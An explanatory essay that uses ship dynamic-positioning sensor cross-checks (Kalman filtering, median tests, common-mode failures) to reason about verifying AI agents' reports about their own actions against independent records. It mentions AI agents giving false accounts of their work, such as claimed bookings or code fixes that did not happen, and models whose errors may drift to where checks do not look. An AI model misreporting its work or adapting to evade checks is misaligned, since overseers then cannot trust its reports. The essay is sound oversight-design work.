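# Checking an AI system's reports about itself against independent measurements: what ship dynamic positioning can teach

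## How a ship knows where it is, and what an AI system says about itself

Dynamic positioning (DP) is the computer control of a vessel's thrusters to hold its position and heading without anchors. The computer gets the vessel's position from several instruments, called position references, which work on different physical principles. If one reference's readings diverge from the others', the computer can stop using it. AI systems that carry out tasks, such as booking a flight or repairing a program, raise a similar problem. They usually finish by reporting what they did, but the report may be wrong, and checking it requires other records of the same events. How well the ships' method suits AI systems depends on how closely those records resemble a ship's instruments, and in some respects the resemblance is weak.

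### What dynamic positioning is for

DP dates from the 1960s and has since become the main way for vessels to hold position on the US Outer Continental Shelf, according to the US Coast Guard's *Introduction to Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2019). Anchors are slow to lay and of little use in very deep water. A DP system consists of a power plant, thrusters and a control system, and it controls three of a vessel's six motions: surge (forward and aft), sway (sideways) and yaw (turning, which changes heading). It does not control pitch, roll or heave, but sensors measure them so that the computer can correct the position readings.

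How far a vessel can safely drift depends on the job. Ten metres may be harmless in one operation and cause an accident in another. The *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017), published by IMO, the UN's shipping agency, define a loss of position as the vessel being outside the limits set for the activity in progress.

A drillship has to stay above its well. If it drifts too far, the crew must start an emergency disconnect. The US Coast Guard's *Recent Failures of Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems on Mobile Offshore Drilling Units* (2013) describes three losses of position that ended this way. Two happened after maintenance, when the crew reconnected a faulty thruster and the electrical disturbance knocked out other thrusters. The third happened in a storm, when the ship had only half its available generators running. The Coast Guard was more worried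 that a ship could drift when, for example, the well's safety valve has something in it that its shears cannot cut. The crew may then lose control of the well, which can kill people and cause pollution.

Divers are at even greater risk. *Serious DP diving incident* (2013), from the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), describes a case in which two divers were working inside a steel frame on the seabed, 90 m down, when the data line between the control computers and the rest of the system jammed. The thruster commands fell to zero, as designed for such a fault, and the ship drifted 240 m. One diver's umbilical, which carried his gas, hot water and communications, snagged and broke. He switched to his reserve gas and climbed onto the roof of the frame, where his colleague found him unconscious, but he survived.

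NOPSEMA's *Vessel loss of position while diving* (2021) describes a smaller incident. Someone on the bridge seems to have switched off surge control by putting a notepad down on the DP console. The vessel drifted more than 40 m, and according to the Australian regulator, the first person to notice was a diver who felt his umbilical go tight.

Cargo work has narrow limits because a supply vessel beside an installation must stay within reach of the crane and any hoses (Fiander, *Are DPOs overconfident in the technology?*, 2024). IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 02-24* (2024) describes a supply vessel that was already running its thrusters at 77% of capacity against the wash of the pipelaying ship alongside. A quarter of an hour later it lost one thruster, and the wash pushed it off position. *Dynamic Positioning System Failures on Offshore Supply Vessels* (US Coast Guard and BSEE, 2015) describes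 another supply vessel that drifted while attached to a wellhead and tore off the valve assembly on top.

None of these accidents began with a wrong position reading, which is fairly typical. IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025) lists position references as the main cause of 30 of the 227 DP events that members had reported for 2025 by mid-December, behind thrusters (60), power (44) and computers (33). Comparing position references with one another helps guard against wrong readings, but a ship with a correct reading can still drift if its thrusters, power or computers fail.

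### Five ways to measure a position

IMCA set out the physics of each instrument in its *Guidance on Position Reference Systems and Sensors for DP Operations* (2020).

Satellite positioning gives a place on the earth's surface. The ship's receiver times radio signals from satellites about 20,000 km up, turns each travel time into a distance, and computes latitude and longitude from three or more distances. Errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits, and delays in the atmosphere, spoil the raw figures. Differential satellite positioning (DGNSS, or DGPS where it uses GPS alone) therefore adds a second receiver at a surveyed point. For each satellite, that station computes

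correction = true distance − measured distance

and broadcasts it, and the ship adds the correction to its own measurement. This works because both receivers suffer nearly the same errors at the same moment. A correction goes stale in about 20 seconds, and the usual accuracy is 2 to 5 m.

Acoustic systems use sound, which travels much better than radio under water. A unit beneath the hull sends a pulse, a transponder on the seabed replies, and half the delay multiplied by the speed of sound gives the distance. Long-baseline systems combine distances to at least three transponders at known positions. Ultra-short-baseline systems can work with one, because their receiving elements, about 10 cm apart, also measure the direction of the reply. They rely on the ship's gyrocompass and motion sensor to interpret that direction.

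A taut wire system is simpler. The crew lowers a weight to the seabed, machinery on deck keeps the wire at constant tension, and sensors at the top measure how far the wire leans as the ship moves. For a straight wire of length L at an angle θ from the vertical, the ship's horizontal distance from the weight is L sin θ. With 100 m of wire and a lean of 5 degrees, the distance is 8.7 m.

Laser systems measure distance by timing a pulse of light from the ship to a reflector on a nearby structure and back, and they get the bearing from the angle of the scanner. Microwave radar does much the same with radio waves. Its targets can add a unique code to the signal they return, which keeps the ship from locking on to the wrong one. Heavy rain or fog hardly affects the radar. Both instruments give a position relative to the target, so if the target is on a floating platform that swings on its moorings,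 the reading changes as the platform moves.

Combining different position references is useful because different things disturb each one. Air bubbles from the thrusters can drown out an acoustic signal without affecting a satellite receiver, and fog can hide a reflector without moving a weight on the seabed. The IMO therefore asks for references based on different principles, and for more than one even on the simplest class of DP vessel.

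Besides the instruments, the controller has a vessel model, a running mathematical prediction of where the vessel should be. IMCA calls it a last resort for when every reference is lost. The ship can then use the prediction to hold roughly still for a while, but the prediction's errors grow because nothing corrects them. Unlike the instrument readings, the prediction is computed by the controller, partly from the instruments' earlier readings.

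### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that decides for itself which steps to take towards a goal. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the developer Anthropic, divides an agent into four parts, using an expense claim as an example. The model reads the receipts and chooses the next step. The harness holds the model's instructions and limits, such as a rule to flag any sum over a hundred dollars. Tools connect the model to services like the company's expense software. The environment is where the agent runs, and determines which files and systems it can reach.

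Other writers give the harness a larger role. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines it as the infrastructure between the model's output and any action in the outside world. In each round, the harness assembles the text the model will see. The model replies with text that may include a request to use a tool. The harness checks the request against its permissions, carries it out, adds the result to the session and starts again. It usually keeps the log as well.

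This larger definition is the useful one for judging self-reports, because a language model does not observe its actions directly. It requests an action and later receives text about the result, so everything it can correctly report about the run comes through the harness. A fault in the harness can make both the model's report and the log wrong.

### Three kinds of self-report

A self-report is what an AI system states, in its answer or its log, about its inputs, actions or use of resources.

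Reports about inputs describe what the system received. For example, an assistant asked to read a long contract may answer that it has read the whole document and found no penalty clause. Liu describes a common design in which the harness shows the model only a short preview of a very large tool output and stores the rest on disk, where the model can fetch it piece by piece. If the model never fetched the rest, its claim to have read the whole document is false, even though the file was available and the harness opened it.

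Some of an AI system's reports about itself describe its actions. In the standard example, from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examines ten claims of code fixes from a working multi-agent system. Four failed a mechanical check that looked for the named piece of code and the place where the program calls it. Two of those four gave the wrong location for the fix. Ten claims from one system are not enough to estimate a general error rate, but the check did not require anyone to judge the quality of the repair.

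Reports about resource use cover the time, tool calls, money, or tokens that a task consumed. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. An assistant may tell its user that a piece of research took three searches when the search provider's bill shows forty. Agents seem to be poor at estimating such quantities. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents predicted their own token use before starting a task, and their predictions correlated only modestly with actual use and were systematically too low. An agent reporting after a task can do better if the harness shows it the measured usage, but it is then repeating the harness's figure.

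The reservation in the airline's database and the provider's bill are external measurements, which are records of the same event made by systems that neither the AI system nor its harness controls. The harness's log, however detailed, is not an external measurement.

### The argument for carrying the method over

Put in DP terms, the self-report takes the place of the suspect position reference, and the external records take the place of the others. The comparison draws on two separate literatures, marine engineering and AI evaluation, and has no established literature of its own. The argument for it needs four premises:

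1. The references fail independently.
2. The report and the references describe the same quantity, so a mismatch means an error.
3. The checked system does not produce the references.
4. Its errors do not adapt to the check.

The conclusion is that a mismatch exposes a false report.

In the flight booking example, the agent reports a booking, but the airline has no reservation and the bank has no charge. By the second premise, all three sources bear on the same fact, so at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement alone doesn't show that the agent is wrong, because airlines and banks also lose records.

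The first premise supplies the missing weight, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose that 5% of such reports are false, that each outside record misses a genuine booking once in a hundred times, and that neither ever shows a booking that does not exist. If the airline's record alone is empty, the probability that the report is false is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 84%.

If both records are empty and they fail independently, a genuine booking escapes both only once in ten thousand times, and the probability rises to

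0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.8%.

But if the bank's record is only a copy of the airline's feed, the second empty record adds no new evidence and the figure stays at 84%. DP engineers call failures that share a cause common-mode failures.

The third premise keeps the agent's mistake out of the evidence. If the user had checked the report against a confirmation file that the agent wrote, the two would have agreed because both contained the same error. On a ship, physics mostly prevents this, since a taut wire leans at the same angle whatever the controller has computed, but it doesn't protect the vessel model from the controller's errors.

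The fourth premise is that errors in the next thousand bookings will keep falling where the check looks, as today's do. The way a seabed weight drags does not depend on what the check can detect. But IMCA warns of regions where people jam or spoof satellite signals, and a competent spoofer will try to make the false signals look plausible. An AI model's errors could shift to where the check doesn't look for a more ordinary reason, since its developers may train it on the results of the checks it has to pass.

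The inference also can't show that a report is true, because a report that matches every record may still be false in some respect that nobody recorded. If the four premises hold, they establish that the statement was wrong, but not why the system made it. It may have been an honest mistake.

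## How a DP controller combines references and rejects bad ones

A DP controller receives several position readings that never quite agree. It has to combine them into one estimate and exclude any faulty reference, using a few simple tests, a weighted average and the vessel model. The tests differ mainly in what they compare a reading with, and this determines which faults they miss.

Cadet (2003), in *Introduction to Kalman Filter and its Use in Dynamic Positioning Systems*, describes the usual order of work. The controller first converts all readings to a common format and corrects them for the ship's motion, because an antenna high on a mast swings sideways whenever the ship rolls. It then tests each reference. Readings that pass go into a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines predictions with noisy measurements by alternating two steps. In the prediction step, the vessel model computes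 where the ship should be now from its last estimated position and speed, the wind and the thrust. In the correction step, the filter moves that prediction part of the way towards the new reading:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

Engineers call the difference in brackets the residual. K is the Kalman gain, a number between 0 and 1 in this simple case. It is larger when the prediction is uncertain and smaller when the reading is noisy. In Cadet's toy example of a stationary ship, the readings have a variance of 9 and the model has a variance of 4. The gain starts close to 1, because the starting position is almost unknown, and settles at about 0.5 within a few readings. The gains Cadet plots for a real ship, the drillship Deepwater Frontier, are all below 0.1, so a single reading moves the estimate only slightly.

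### Tests on one reference at a time

IMCA lists five tests that most DP controllers apply: freeze, variance, prediction, divergence and median. The list dates from 2020, and IMCA left it unchanged in the latest revision of its guidance, in April 2024. IMCA describes the tests in words, and manufacturers implement them differently, but simple formulas can show how they work.

The freeze test rejects a reference whose readings have stopped changing. The controller takes the readings from a recent period, say the last 30 seconds, and checks whether

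largest reading − smallest reading < limit

A working reference never goes 30 seconds without some variation, because the sea moves the ship and every instrument has noise. If a receiver hangs and keeps repeating its last position, the variation drops to zero. This fault is dangerous because the frozen reading can look excellent. If the ship was on station when the receiver hung, the reading keeps showing it on station wherever it goes afterwards. A receiver that stops sending altogether is easier to notice because the controller raises a timeout alarm. The freeze test, which checks for this lack of variation, misses any wrong reading that keeps changing.

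The variance test looks for the opposite problem, readings that scatter too much. For n recent readings the controller computes

variance = sum of (reading − average reading)² / (n − 1)

and compares the result with a limit. This catches an acoustic system whose signal is breaking up in the bubbles from the thrusters, for example. It misses a reading that is steady and wrong. If the weight at the end of a taut wire slides five metres along the seabed and stops, the readings scatter no more around the wrong position than they did around the right one.

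Neither test uses information from outside the reference, so neither can show that a reading is correct. In the flight booking example, the nearest equivalent would be checking that the agent's confirmation number has the right number of characters.

### Tests against the vessel model

The prediction test compares each reading with the position that the vessel model predicts, and rejects the reference if

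|reading − prediction| > limit

According to IMCA, the limit depends on the model's estimate and on how accurate the reference currently is. A common choice with Kalman filters is

limit = 3 × √(σp² + σr²)

where σp is the standard deviation of the prediction and σr that of the reference. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A satellite receiver with a standard deviation of 0.5 m then has a limit of about 1.7 m, while a taut wire with 1.5 m has a limit of 4.6 m. The noisier instrument can be much further out before it fails the test.

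This test works best on sudden jumps in measured position. IMCA mentions a laser system that locked on to a crew member standing near its reflector. When a laser switches to a false target a few metres from the real one, the measured position changes by that distance from one scan to the next, and a ship of several thousand tonnes cannot move that quickly.

The alarm can also go off when the references are right and the prediction is wrong. In IMCA's *There – but not really there* (2024), a vessel was about 2 m off position and 2 degrees off heading when the controller raised prediction alarms for all of its references, one after another within a couple of seconds. The operator did not fully register them and waited for the thrusters to bring the vessel back, but it kept drifting. Independent instruments rarely fail within seconds of each other, so a run of alarms like this is better evidence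 that the ship is not moving as the model predicts than that the references have failed.

The divergence test, which Cadet calls the slow drift test, uses the same comparison over a longer period. It warns the operator of a systematic deviation before the prediction test rejects the reference. One way to do this is to average the residuals:

|average of the last n residuals| > smaller limit

Averaging residuals cancels most of the random error but leaves a constant offset unchanged. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 residuals with a standard deviation of 1 m has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so an offset of half a metre stands out. Cadet uses a similar criterion to judge whether a filter is working at all. The filter's residuals should average zero and follow no pattern over time.

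In practice averaging helps less than this, because the errors of a satellite receiver change slowly. *Observer Design For Fault-Tolerant Dynamic Positioning Using MEMS Inertial Sensors* (Rogne, 2017) simulated these errors with a standard deviation of 1.1 m and a time constant of four minutes. At five readings a second, 100 readings cover only 20 seconds, so nearly the same error affects all of them.

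Both tests have a more serious weakness. The prediction depends partly on earlier readings from the reference being tested, so a slow enough fault can change the prediction too.

### The median test

The median test avoids this weakness because it leaves the model out and compares the references with one another. The controller sorts the current readings, takes the middle one, and rejects any reference for which

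|reading − median| > limit

IMCA describes this test as mainly for detecting slowly drifting references, and says it needs at least three references. It misses errors smaller than the limit. It also fails if most of the references share an error. For example, two satellite receivers that drift together can make a sound third reference look faulty.

### Weights, and a worked example

References that pass the tests are not equally good, so the controller gives them different weights. In most systems the software sets the weights automatically. As IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 03/23* (2023) explains, it calculates each reference's variance and gives the most weight to the reference with the lowest. The standard formula is

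weight of a reference = (1/σ²) / (sum of 1/σ² for all references)

where σ is the reference's standard deviation. If the errors are independent and average zero, no other weighted average has a lower variance.

Suppose a ship is holding its position at 0 m along one axis. Its satellite receiver has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, its acoustic system 1.0 m and its taut wire 1.5 m. The values of 1/σ² are 4, 1 and 0.44, which add up to 5.44, so the weights are about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.43 m, slightly lower than the satellite receiver's.

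Now the taut wire's weight starts to drag along the seabed. The wire's reading drifts to 4.2 m, while the satellite receiver reads 0.3 m and the acoustic system 0.1 m. With the weights to three decimal places, the estimate is

0.735 × 0.3 + 0.184 × 0.1 + 0.082 × 4.2 ≈ 0.58 m

If the model predicts 0.2 m, the prediction test does not reject the wire, because the wire's residual of 4.0 m is inside its limit of 4.6 m. The median test has a limit of 3 m, and the wire is 3.9 m from the three readings' median of 0.3 m, so the controller rejects it. The satellite receiver and the acoustic system then have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate falls to 0.26 m.

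The same test would not have rejected the wire if it had used the mean instead of the median. The wire's error pulls the mean of the three readings up to 1.53 m, which is only 2.67 m from the wire's own reading.

The wire did little harm even before the controller rejected it, because its weight was low. A fault in the satellite receiver would do more harm, because the receiver's weight is 0.73. Its reading could drift by almost 3 m without failing the median test, which would shift the estimate by up to 2.2 m. The controller would then move the ship the same distance in the opposite direction to bring the estimate back to zero.

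The weighting formula can also give too much weight to a wrong reference, because variance measures only how much the readings scatter, and steady readings can still be wrong. A frozen reference has no variance and would take all the weight if the freeze test did not remove it first. Satellite receivers are a milder case because they update often and have little short-term noise. Cadet warns that the filter will give them too much weight unless its designers allow for this. IMCA's *Case Study* (2023) on confusion between position references mentions ships on which two satellite receivers had 90% of the weight and two acoustic references only 10%. Some controllers therefore let the operator reduce the satellite share.

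### Detecting a fault and isolating it

Engineers distinguish detection, which is noticing that some source is wrong, from isolation, which is finding out which one. Two references are enough for detection. If a ship has only the satellite receiver at 0.3 m and the wire at 4.2 m, the 3.9 m gap shows that at least one of them is wrong. But the median of two readings is halfway between them, so both are always the same distance from it, and any limit on that distance will either pass both or reject both.

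A third reference lets the controller isolate the fault. When the acoustic system reads 0.1 m, the wire is the one that disagrees with the other two. This assumes that only one reference is wrong, which is reasonable if they fail independently, since two independent faults would seldom produce the same false position.

A controller with two references could also favour whichever has been more reliable in the past, much as the flight booking calculation used general error rates. A third source adds evidence about the particular case.

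IMO's guidelines follow the same reasoning. They divide DP vessels into three equipment classes by which single faults a vessel must withstand without losing position. A class 1 vessel may lose position after a single fault, and two independent references are enough. A class 2 vessel has to hold its position after a fault in any active component, such as a generator or a thruster, and a class 3 vessel even after fire or flooding in any one compartment. Under the guidelines, class 2 and 3 vessels should have at least three independent references, not all of the same type, available to the controller at the same time. IMCA describes this as three references on at least two different principles. On class 3 vessels, one of the three also has to feed the backup control system directly, from behind a fire-resistant division.

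Ships do not always operate with the references the rule requires. IMCA's *Unreliable position reference systems leads to incident* (2019) describes a vessel that was moving with only two satellite receivers online, both with poor signals. It began to swing back and forth, further from the set point each time. IMCA commented that two satellite receivers are not enough for class 2 work.

Adding references does not always help isolate the faulty ones either. In the 2023 case, a class 2 vessel supporting divers was using two satellite receivers and two acoustic references, all equally weighted. After the vessel changed position, the acoustic readings became unstable and the positions from the two pairs diverged. Neither pair had a majority, and the controller took a median between the good pair and the bad one. The crew then deselected one of the satellite receivers, which left the two faulty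 acoustic references in the majority. The vessel moved 37 m from its desired position, and repeatedly recalibrating the references made things worse.

The table applies the median test with a 3 m limit to the taut wire example and to invented readings for a case like this one. In the last two rows, the acoustic references are the faulty ones.

| References in use | Readings (m) | Median (m) | Distance from median (m) | Result |
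|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, wire | 0.3, 4.2 | 2.25 | 1.95, 1.95 | Rejects neither |
| Satellite, acoustic, wire | 0.3, 0.1, 4.2 | 0.3 | 0, 0.2, 3.9 | Rejects the wire |
| Two satellite, two acoustic | 0.1, 0.3, 4.1, 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.1, 1.9, 1.9, 2.1 | Rejects none |
| One satellite, two acoustic | 0.3, 4.1, 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.8, 0, 0.2 | Rejects the good satellite receiver |

IMCA says that deselecting one reference of a pair without first checking the signal quality of each is effectively guessing. It thinks automatic weighting could have helped, because the acoustic signals were poor, but that a controller may still struggle when both references in a pair move away together. Other evidence settled the disagreement afterwards. The manufacturer found no satellite faults in the logs, and the ship's separate survey receivers agreed with the two DP satellite receivers. A taut wire might have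 settled it during the event by giving the controller a fifth reading, based on a third measurement principle.

### How a slow drift passes for a current

The vessel model must account for the forces on the ship. It computes the wind force from measured wind speed and the thrust from thruster feedback. No instrument measures the remaining forces, so the model combines them into a single term that engineers call "current". Cadet describes this term as all the outside forces except wind, so it includes the real sea current, the force of the waves and any errors in the model itself. The filter estimates it from the residuals. If position readings are consistently north of the prediction, the filter raises its estimate of the force pushing north.

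Suppose a ship depends on one satellite receiver, and the receiver's error grows northward by 1 cm per second. Each reading is slightly north of the prediction, so the filter raises its estimate of the northward current. This moves the next predictions north along with the faulty readings, and the residuals shrink. The controller thrusts south to counter a current that does not exist. The ship moves south at 1 cm per second, while the reading stays at the set point. After an hour the ship is 36 m south of where the screen shows it.

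The controller cannot find the error from these measurements. A ship at rest in a current that has grown by 1 cm per second needs the same thrust and gives the same reading as a ship moving at 1 cm per second with a receiver drifting the other way. Tidal currents often change by more than that in an hour, so the new estimate would not look odd to the operator.

Even a filter with no current term would let this drift through. With a gain K and one reading per second, the residual grows until each correction matches the drift, and it settles at

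residual = drift per second / K

For a drift of 1 cm per second and a gain of 0.05, that is 20 cm. The prediction test's limit for the satellite receiver was about 1.7 m, so with these settings the test would reject the receiver only if the drift reached nearly 9 cm per second. The term for estimated current lets even faster drifts through. The divergence test may give a warning before the estimated current has caught up with the drift.

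Some systems let operators choose a "tight" filter, which follows the model more closely, or a "relaxed" one, which follows the readings. A tight filter has a smaller gain, so a drifting reference produces larger residuals and is easier to notice. But it is slower to respond when the ship really moves. Cadet warns that a filter stops working properly if its gain becomes too small while the readings still contain useful information.

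Other references are a better safeguard. If the ship also has an acoustic system and a taut wire, their readings will diverge from the satellite receiver's as the ship is driven off, and the median test will reject the receiver once the gap exceeds the limit. By then the ship will have moved about 2 m with the earlier weights, rather than 36 m.

Rogne investigated whether inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, could do this job on a ship with only two satellite receivers. Position estimates from cheap inertial sensors alone soon become inaccurate, but the sensors can help show whether the ship really moved. In the simulation, one receiver's reported position drifted by 0.4 m per second until it was 20 m off. The distance between the two receivers' reported positions revealed the fault. The software then tried to identify the faulty receiver by comparing each one with an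 estimate that combined its readings with the inertial data.

Rogne tried three ways of estimating the ship's tilt and heading, which the software needs to interpret the accelerations. Two of them did not use the satellite positions, and with these the faulty receiver stood out. The third used them and was slightly more accurate than the others when nothing was wrong, but when the receiver drifted, the estimate adjusted to the drift and the residual stayed too small to identify the fault. Rogne thought better tuning might have helped, but with somewhat worse performance and stability.

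This bears on the third premise of the argument for AI systems, that the checked system does not produce its own references. In Rogne's simulation, the satellite receiver did not produce the estimate, but it supplied some of the data, and that was enough to hide the fault.

### The same tests inside a satellite receiver

Satellite navigation has its own version of these methods, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver has to find four unknowns: its latitude, longitude, height and clock error. Four satellites provide just enough information, so any four measured distances fit some position perfectly, even if one of them is wrong. With a fifth satellite, a wrong distance may not fit the others, and the receiver can detect a fault. With a sixth, it can look for the faulty satellite by leaving out each one in turn and checking whether the other five agree.

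RAIM follows the same rule as a DP ship's references along one axis. In general, detecting a fault takes one more measurement than there are unknowns, and isolating a single fault takes two more than there are unknowns. Along one axis there is one unknown, so one reference gives a position, two can reveal a fault, and three can identify the faulty reference. Detection and isolation also require good geometry and independent faults. RAIM can remove one bad satellite before the position reaches the DP controller, but it can't detect false signals that someone has made consistent with one another.

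The statistical theory behind such tests also explains why slow faults are harder to deal with than sudden ones. Salzmann (1993), in *Least Squares Filtering and Testing for Geodetic Navigation Applications*, separated detection, identification (finding which error has occurred) and adaptation (correcting the estimate so that the filter can carry on). The tests compare how well the data fit the assumption of no fault with how well they fit a particular kind of fault. In simulations that included a navigation system for survey ships, detection and identification worked very well, even with several errors at once. But errors that persisted after they began took longer runs of data to test for than isolated bad readings, and more care to correct. Salzmann also found it crucial to specify the likely errors properly in advance. Each test is designed for a particular pattern, so a designer who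 expects only jumps may leave out the test that would have found a drift.

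## When separate references fail together

The median test can pick out a faulty reference only while most of the references are right. It therefore rests on the first premise of the argument, that the references fail independently. Two references are independent if learning that one is wrong does not change the probability that the other is wrong, which means that

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong)

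Whether separate references fail independently depends on what can make each one fail. A ship's equipment list shows how many units there are, who made them and what physics they use, but not everything they depend on. Two satellite receivers from different makers may depend on the same correction signal. A satellite receiver uses radio and an acoustic system uses sound, but both may run on the same power supply.

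IMCA's *Position reference systems* (2018) lists shared causes behind real DP events. They include a single supplier for satellite hardware and corrections, one antenna connected to two satellite systems, a power arrangement that left no references online when a backup supply was lost, and satellite receivers that fed inaccurate data to a ship's gyrocompass. A similar feed to the gyrocompasses contributed to the loss of six references at once, which IMCA reported in 2021.

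### Six references and one correction signal

IMCA's *Configuration* (2021) describes a vessel in the open North Sea that was working with a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), an underwater robot on a cable. The vessel had four DGNSS receivers and two acoustic systems online. That is twice the minimum of three references that IMO sets for class 2 and 3 vessels, and they used two different principles. It lost all six through one chain of events:

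1. The satellite signal that carried the DGNSS corrections failed for 63 minutes.
2. All four DGNSS receivers were using that one source. Under its settings, the controller rejected any DGNSS reference without corrections, so it dropped receivers 2 and 3, and then receivers 1 and 4.
3. Gyrocompasses 1 and 2 took the ship's latitude and speed automatically from the DGNSS. Their settings made them stop all output when that feed failed.
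4. Both acoustic systems took the ship's heading from gyrocompasses 1 and 2, so the controller rejected them as well.
5. The controller had only the vessel model left.

The waves were about four metres high, and IMCA rated the risk of a fast drift-off as potentially high. The crew recalled the ROV. A crane wire was in the water but not attached to anything on the seabed, and the incident caused no damage.

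The link between the satellites and the compasses was hardly needed. A gyrocompass finds north from the earth's rotation and uses the ship's latitude and speed to correct a small error. According to IMCA, a latitude error of 10 degrees or a speed error of five knots may shift the heading by only half a degree. A ship holding still can easily use figures the crew types in, as IMCA recommends.

The acoustic systems should have been safe from the outage too, because they normally used gyrocompasses 3 and 4, which had manual settings. But a survey team had switched the acoustic systems to gyrocompasses 1 and 2 during a calibration, and nobody switched them back or left a note. The operators on watch did not know about the change.

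The acoustic systems did work on a different physical principle, since sound in water does not depend on satellite corrections. But they needed the ship's heading, which came from compasses that depended on the satellites. At least two references would have kept working if the ship had had a second correction source, manual compass settings or the original acoustic connections.

The same few people configure every unit on a ship, so the crew can also be a shared cause of failure. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis (PRA) of a Mobile Offshore Drilling Unit (MODU)*, Thigpen, Boyer and Stewart (2018) calculated that human error contributed most of the risk of a generic class 3 drilling vessel losing position. Generators and thrusters contributed less than 10%, partly because they were in independent groups.

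### Independent equipment on the same ship

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to recognise a shared cause. IMCA's *New equipment, unexpected consequences* (2026) describes a class 2 vessel with two ROVs in the water and only its three DGPS receivers selected as references. Two receivers lost their corrections, and the third received them intermittently. The crew stopped work and landed an ROV on the seabed to give the acoustic system a fixed point. The ship then held its position using the acoustic system and the third receiver.

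The crew at first suspected a cause outside the ship. The correction providers had reported high solar activity, which can disturb satellite signals in the upper atmosphere. The survey team's two DGNSS systems were separate from the ship's, and their corrections had deteriorated too, which seemed to support the solar explanation. But other vessels in the same field were having no trouble, which pointed to a cause on board. The cause was a defective antenna that the survey team had recently installed. It interfered with all three of the ship's receivers, which recovered as soon as the crew disconnected the survey equipment.

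The survey systems were independent of the ship's in ownership and purpose, but they were in the same radio environment, and one of them was causing the problem. The neighbouring ships made a better comparison because they had the same solar conditions and satellites overhead but were far from the antenna.

Using different suppliers does not necessarily protect against interference, which can affect any receiver near its source, but it does protect against other causes of simultaneous failure. IMCA's *Common mode failure of DGNSS* (2017) describes two DGNSS units that locked up at the same moment while a laser reference kept working. The manufacturer suspected interference, but nobody found the root cause. IMCA suggested using two suppliers and two correction services.

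### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose that each of three references is wrong 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that two or more are wrong together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Now suppose that a tenth of each reference's errors come from one cause that affects all three at once. The shared cause operates 0.1% of the time, and each reference is wrong for its own reasons another 0.9% of the time. The probability becomes roughly

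0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.12%

Each reference is as reliable as before, but joint errors are four times as common. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Two or more wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.50% |

When a tenth of the errors share a cause, the probability that all three references are wrong rises by a factor of a thousand. Adding more references with the same weakness would not bring it below 0.1%.

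The flight booking example changes in the same way. When the airline and bank records were independent and both lacked the booking, there was still about a 0.2% chance that it was genuine. If a tenth of the missing entries come from a shared cause, such as an outage at a company that serves both, that chance rises to about 2%, and the user would wrongly accuse the agent ten times as often.

### Two wrong sensors against one right one

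On both ships, the crew knew something was wrong because the references raised alarms. References that keep working and agree on a wrong value are more dangerous, because a majority test then favours them.

This happened on Lufthansa flight 1829 on 5 November 2014, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's federal bureau of aircraft accident investigation. The Airbus A321, with 109 people on board, had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall, so the flight computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a limit.

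The aircraft took off in rain with all three sensors working. During the climb, at about −35°C, sensors 1 and 2 froze in position, one at 4.2 degrees and the other at 4.6, according to the flight recorder. The limit falls as Mach number rises, and it was down to 4.2 degrees by the time the aircraft was near 31,000 feet. The computers were using an angle 0.3 degrees above that. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain levelled off at about 27,000 feet by pulling the control stick fully back, and had to keep pulling to stay level.

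The computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected one that was too far from it. If the true angle had been 1 degree, for example, the average would have been about 3.3 degrees. The two frozen sensors would have been 0.9 and 1.3 degrees from it, and the good one 2.3 degrees. Using the median would have favored the frozen sensors even more, because the median would have been one of their readings. About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that was right.

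The computers calculated with only sensors 1 and 2 as long as both passed the comparison, so the rejection of sensor 3 did not cause the descent. But it misled the people trying to help. The aircraft's fault display listed sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, switching off the unit that processed its data. The crew did so, and nothing changed. After reviewing the readings, the technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off the second unit 55 minutes after the descent began, which disabled the automatic protection, and the aircraft handled normally again.

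Comparing the three sensors could not have shown which two were wrong. A test like a ship's freeze test might have, because the two faulty sensors' readings had been constant for nearly seven minutes before the descent. Airbus provisionally told crews in this situation to switch off two of the three units.

### Programs that share a mistake

Engineers have tried the same kind of redundancy in software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them produce. The versions can still fail together if the teams misunderstand the problem in the same way.

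*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. It then ran a million more, and any output that differed from that of a thoroughly tested reference program counted as a failure.

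Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, going by the reported test statistic. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

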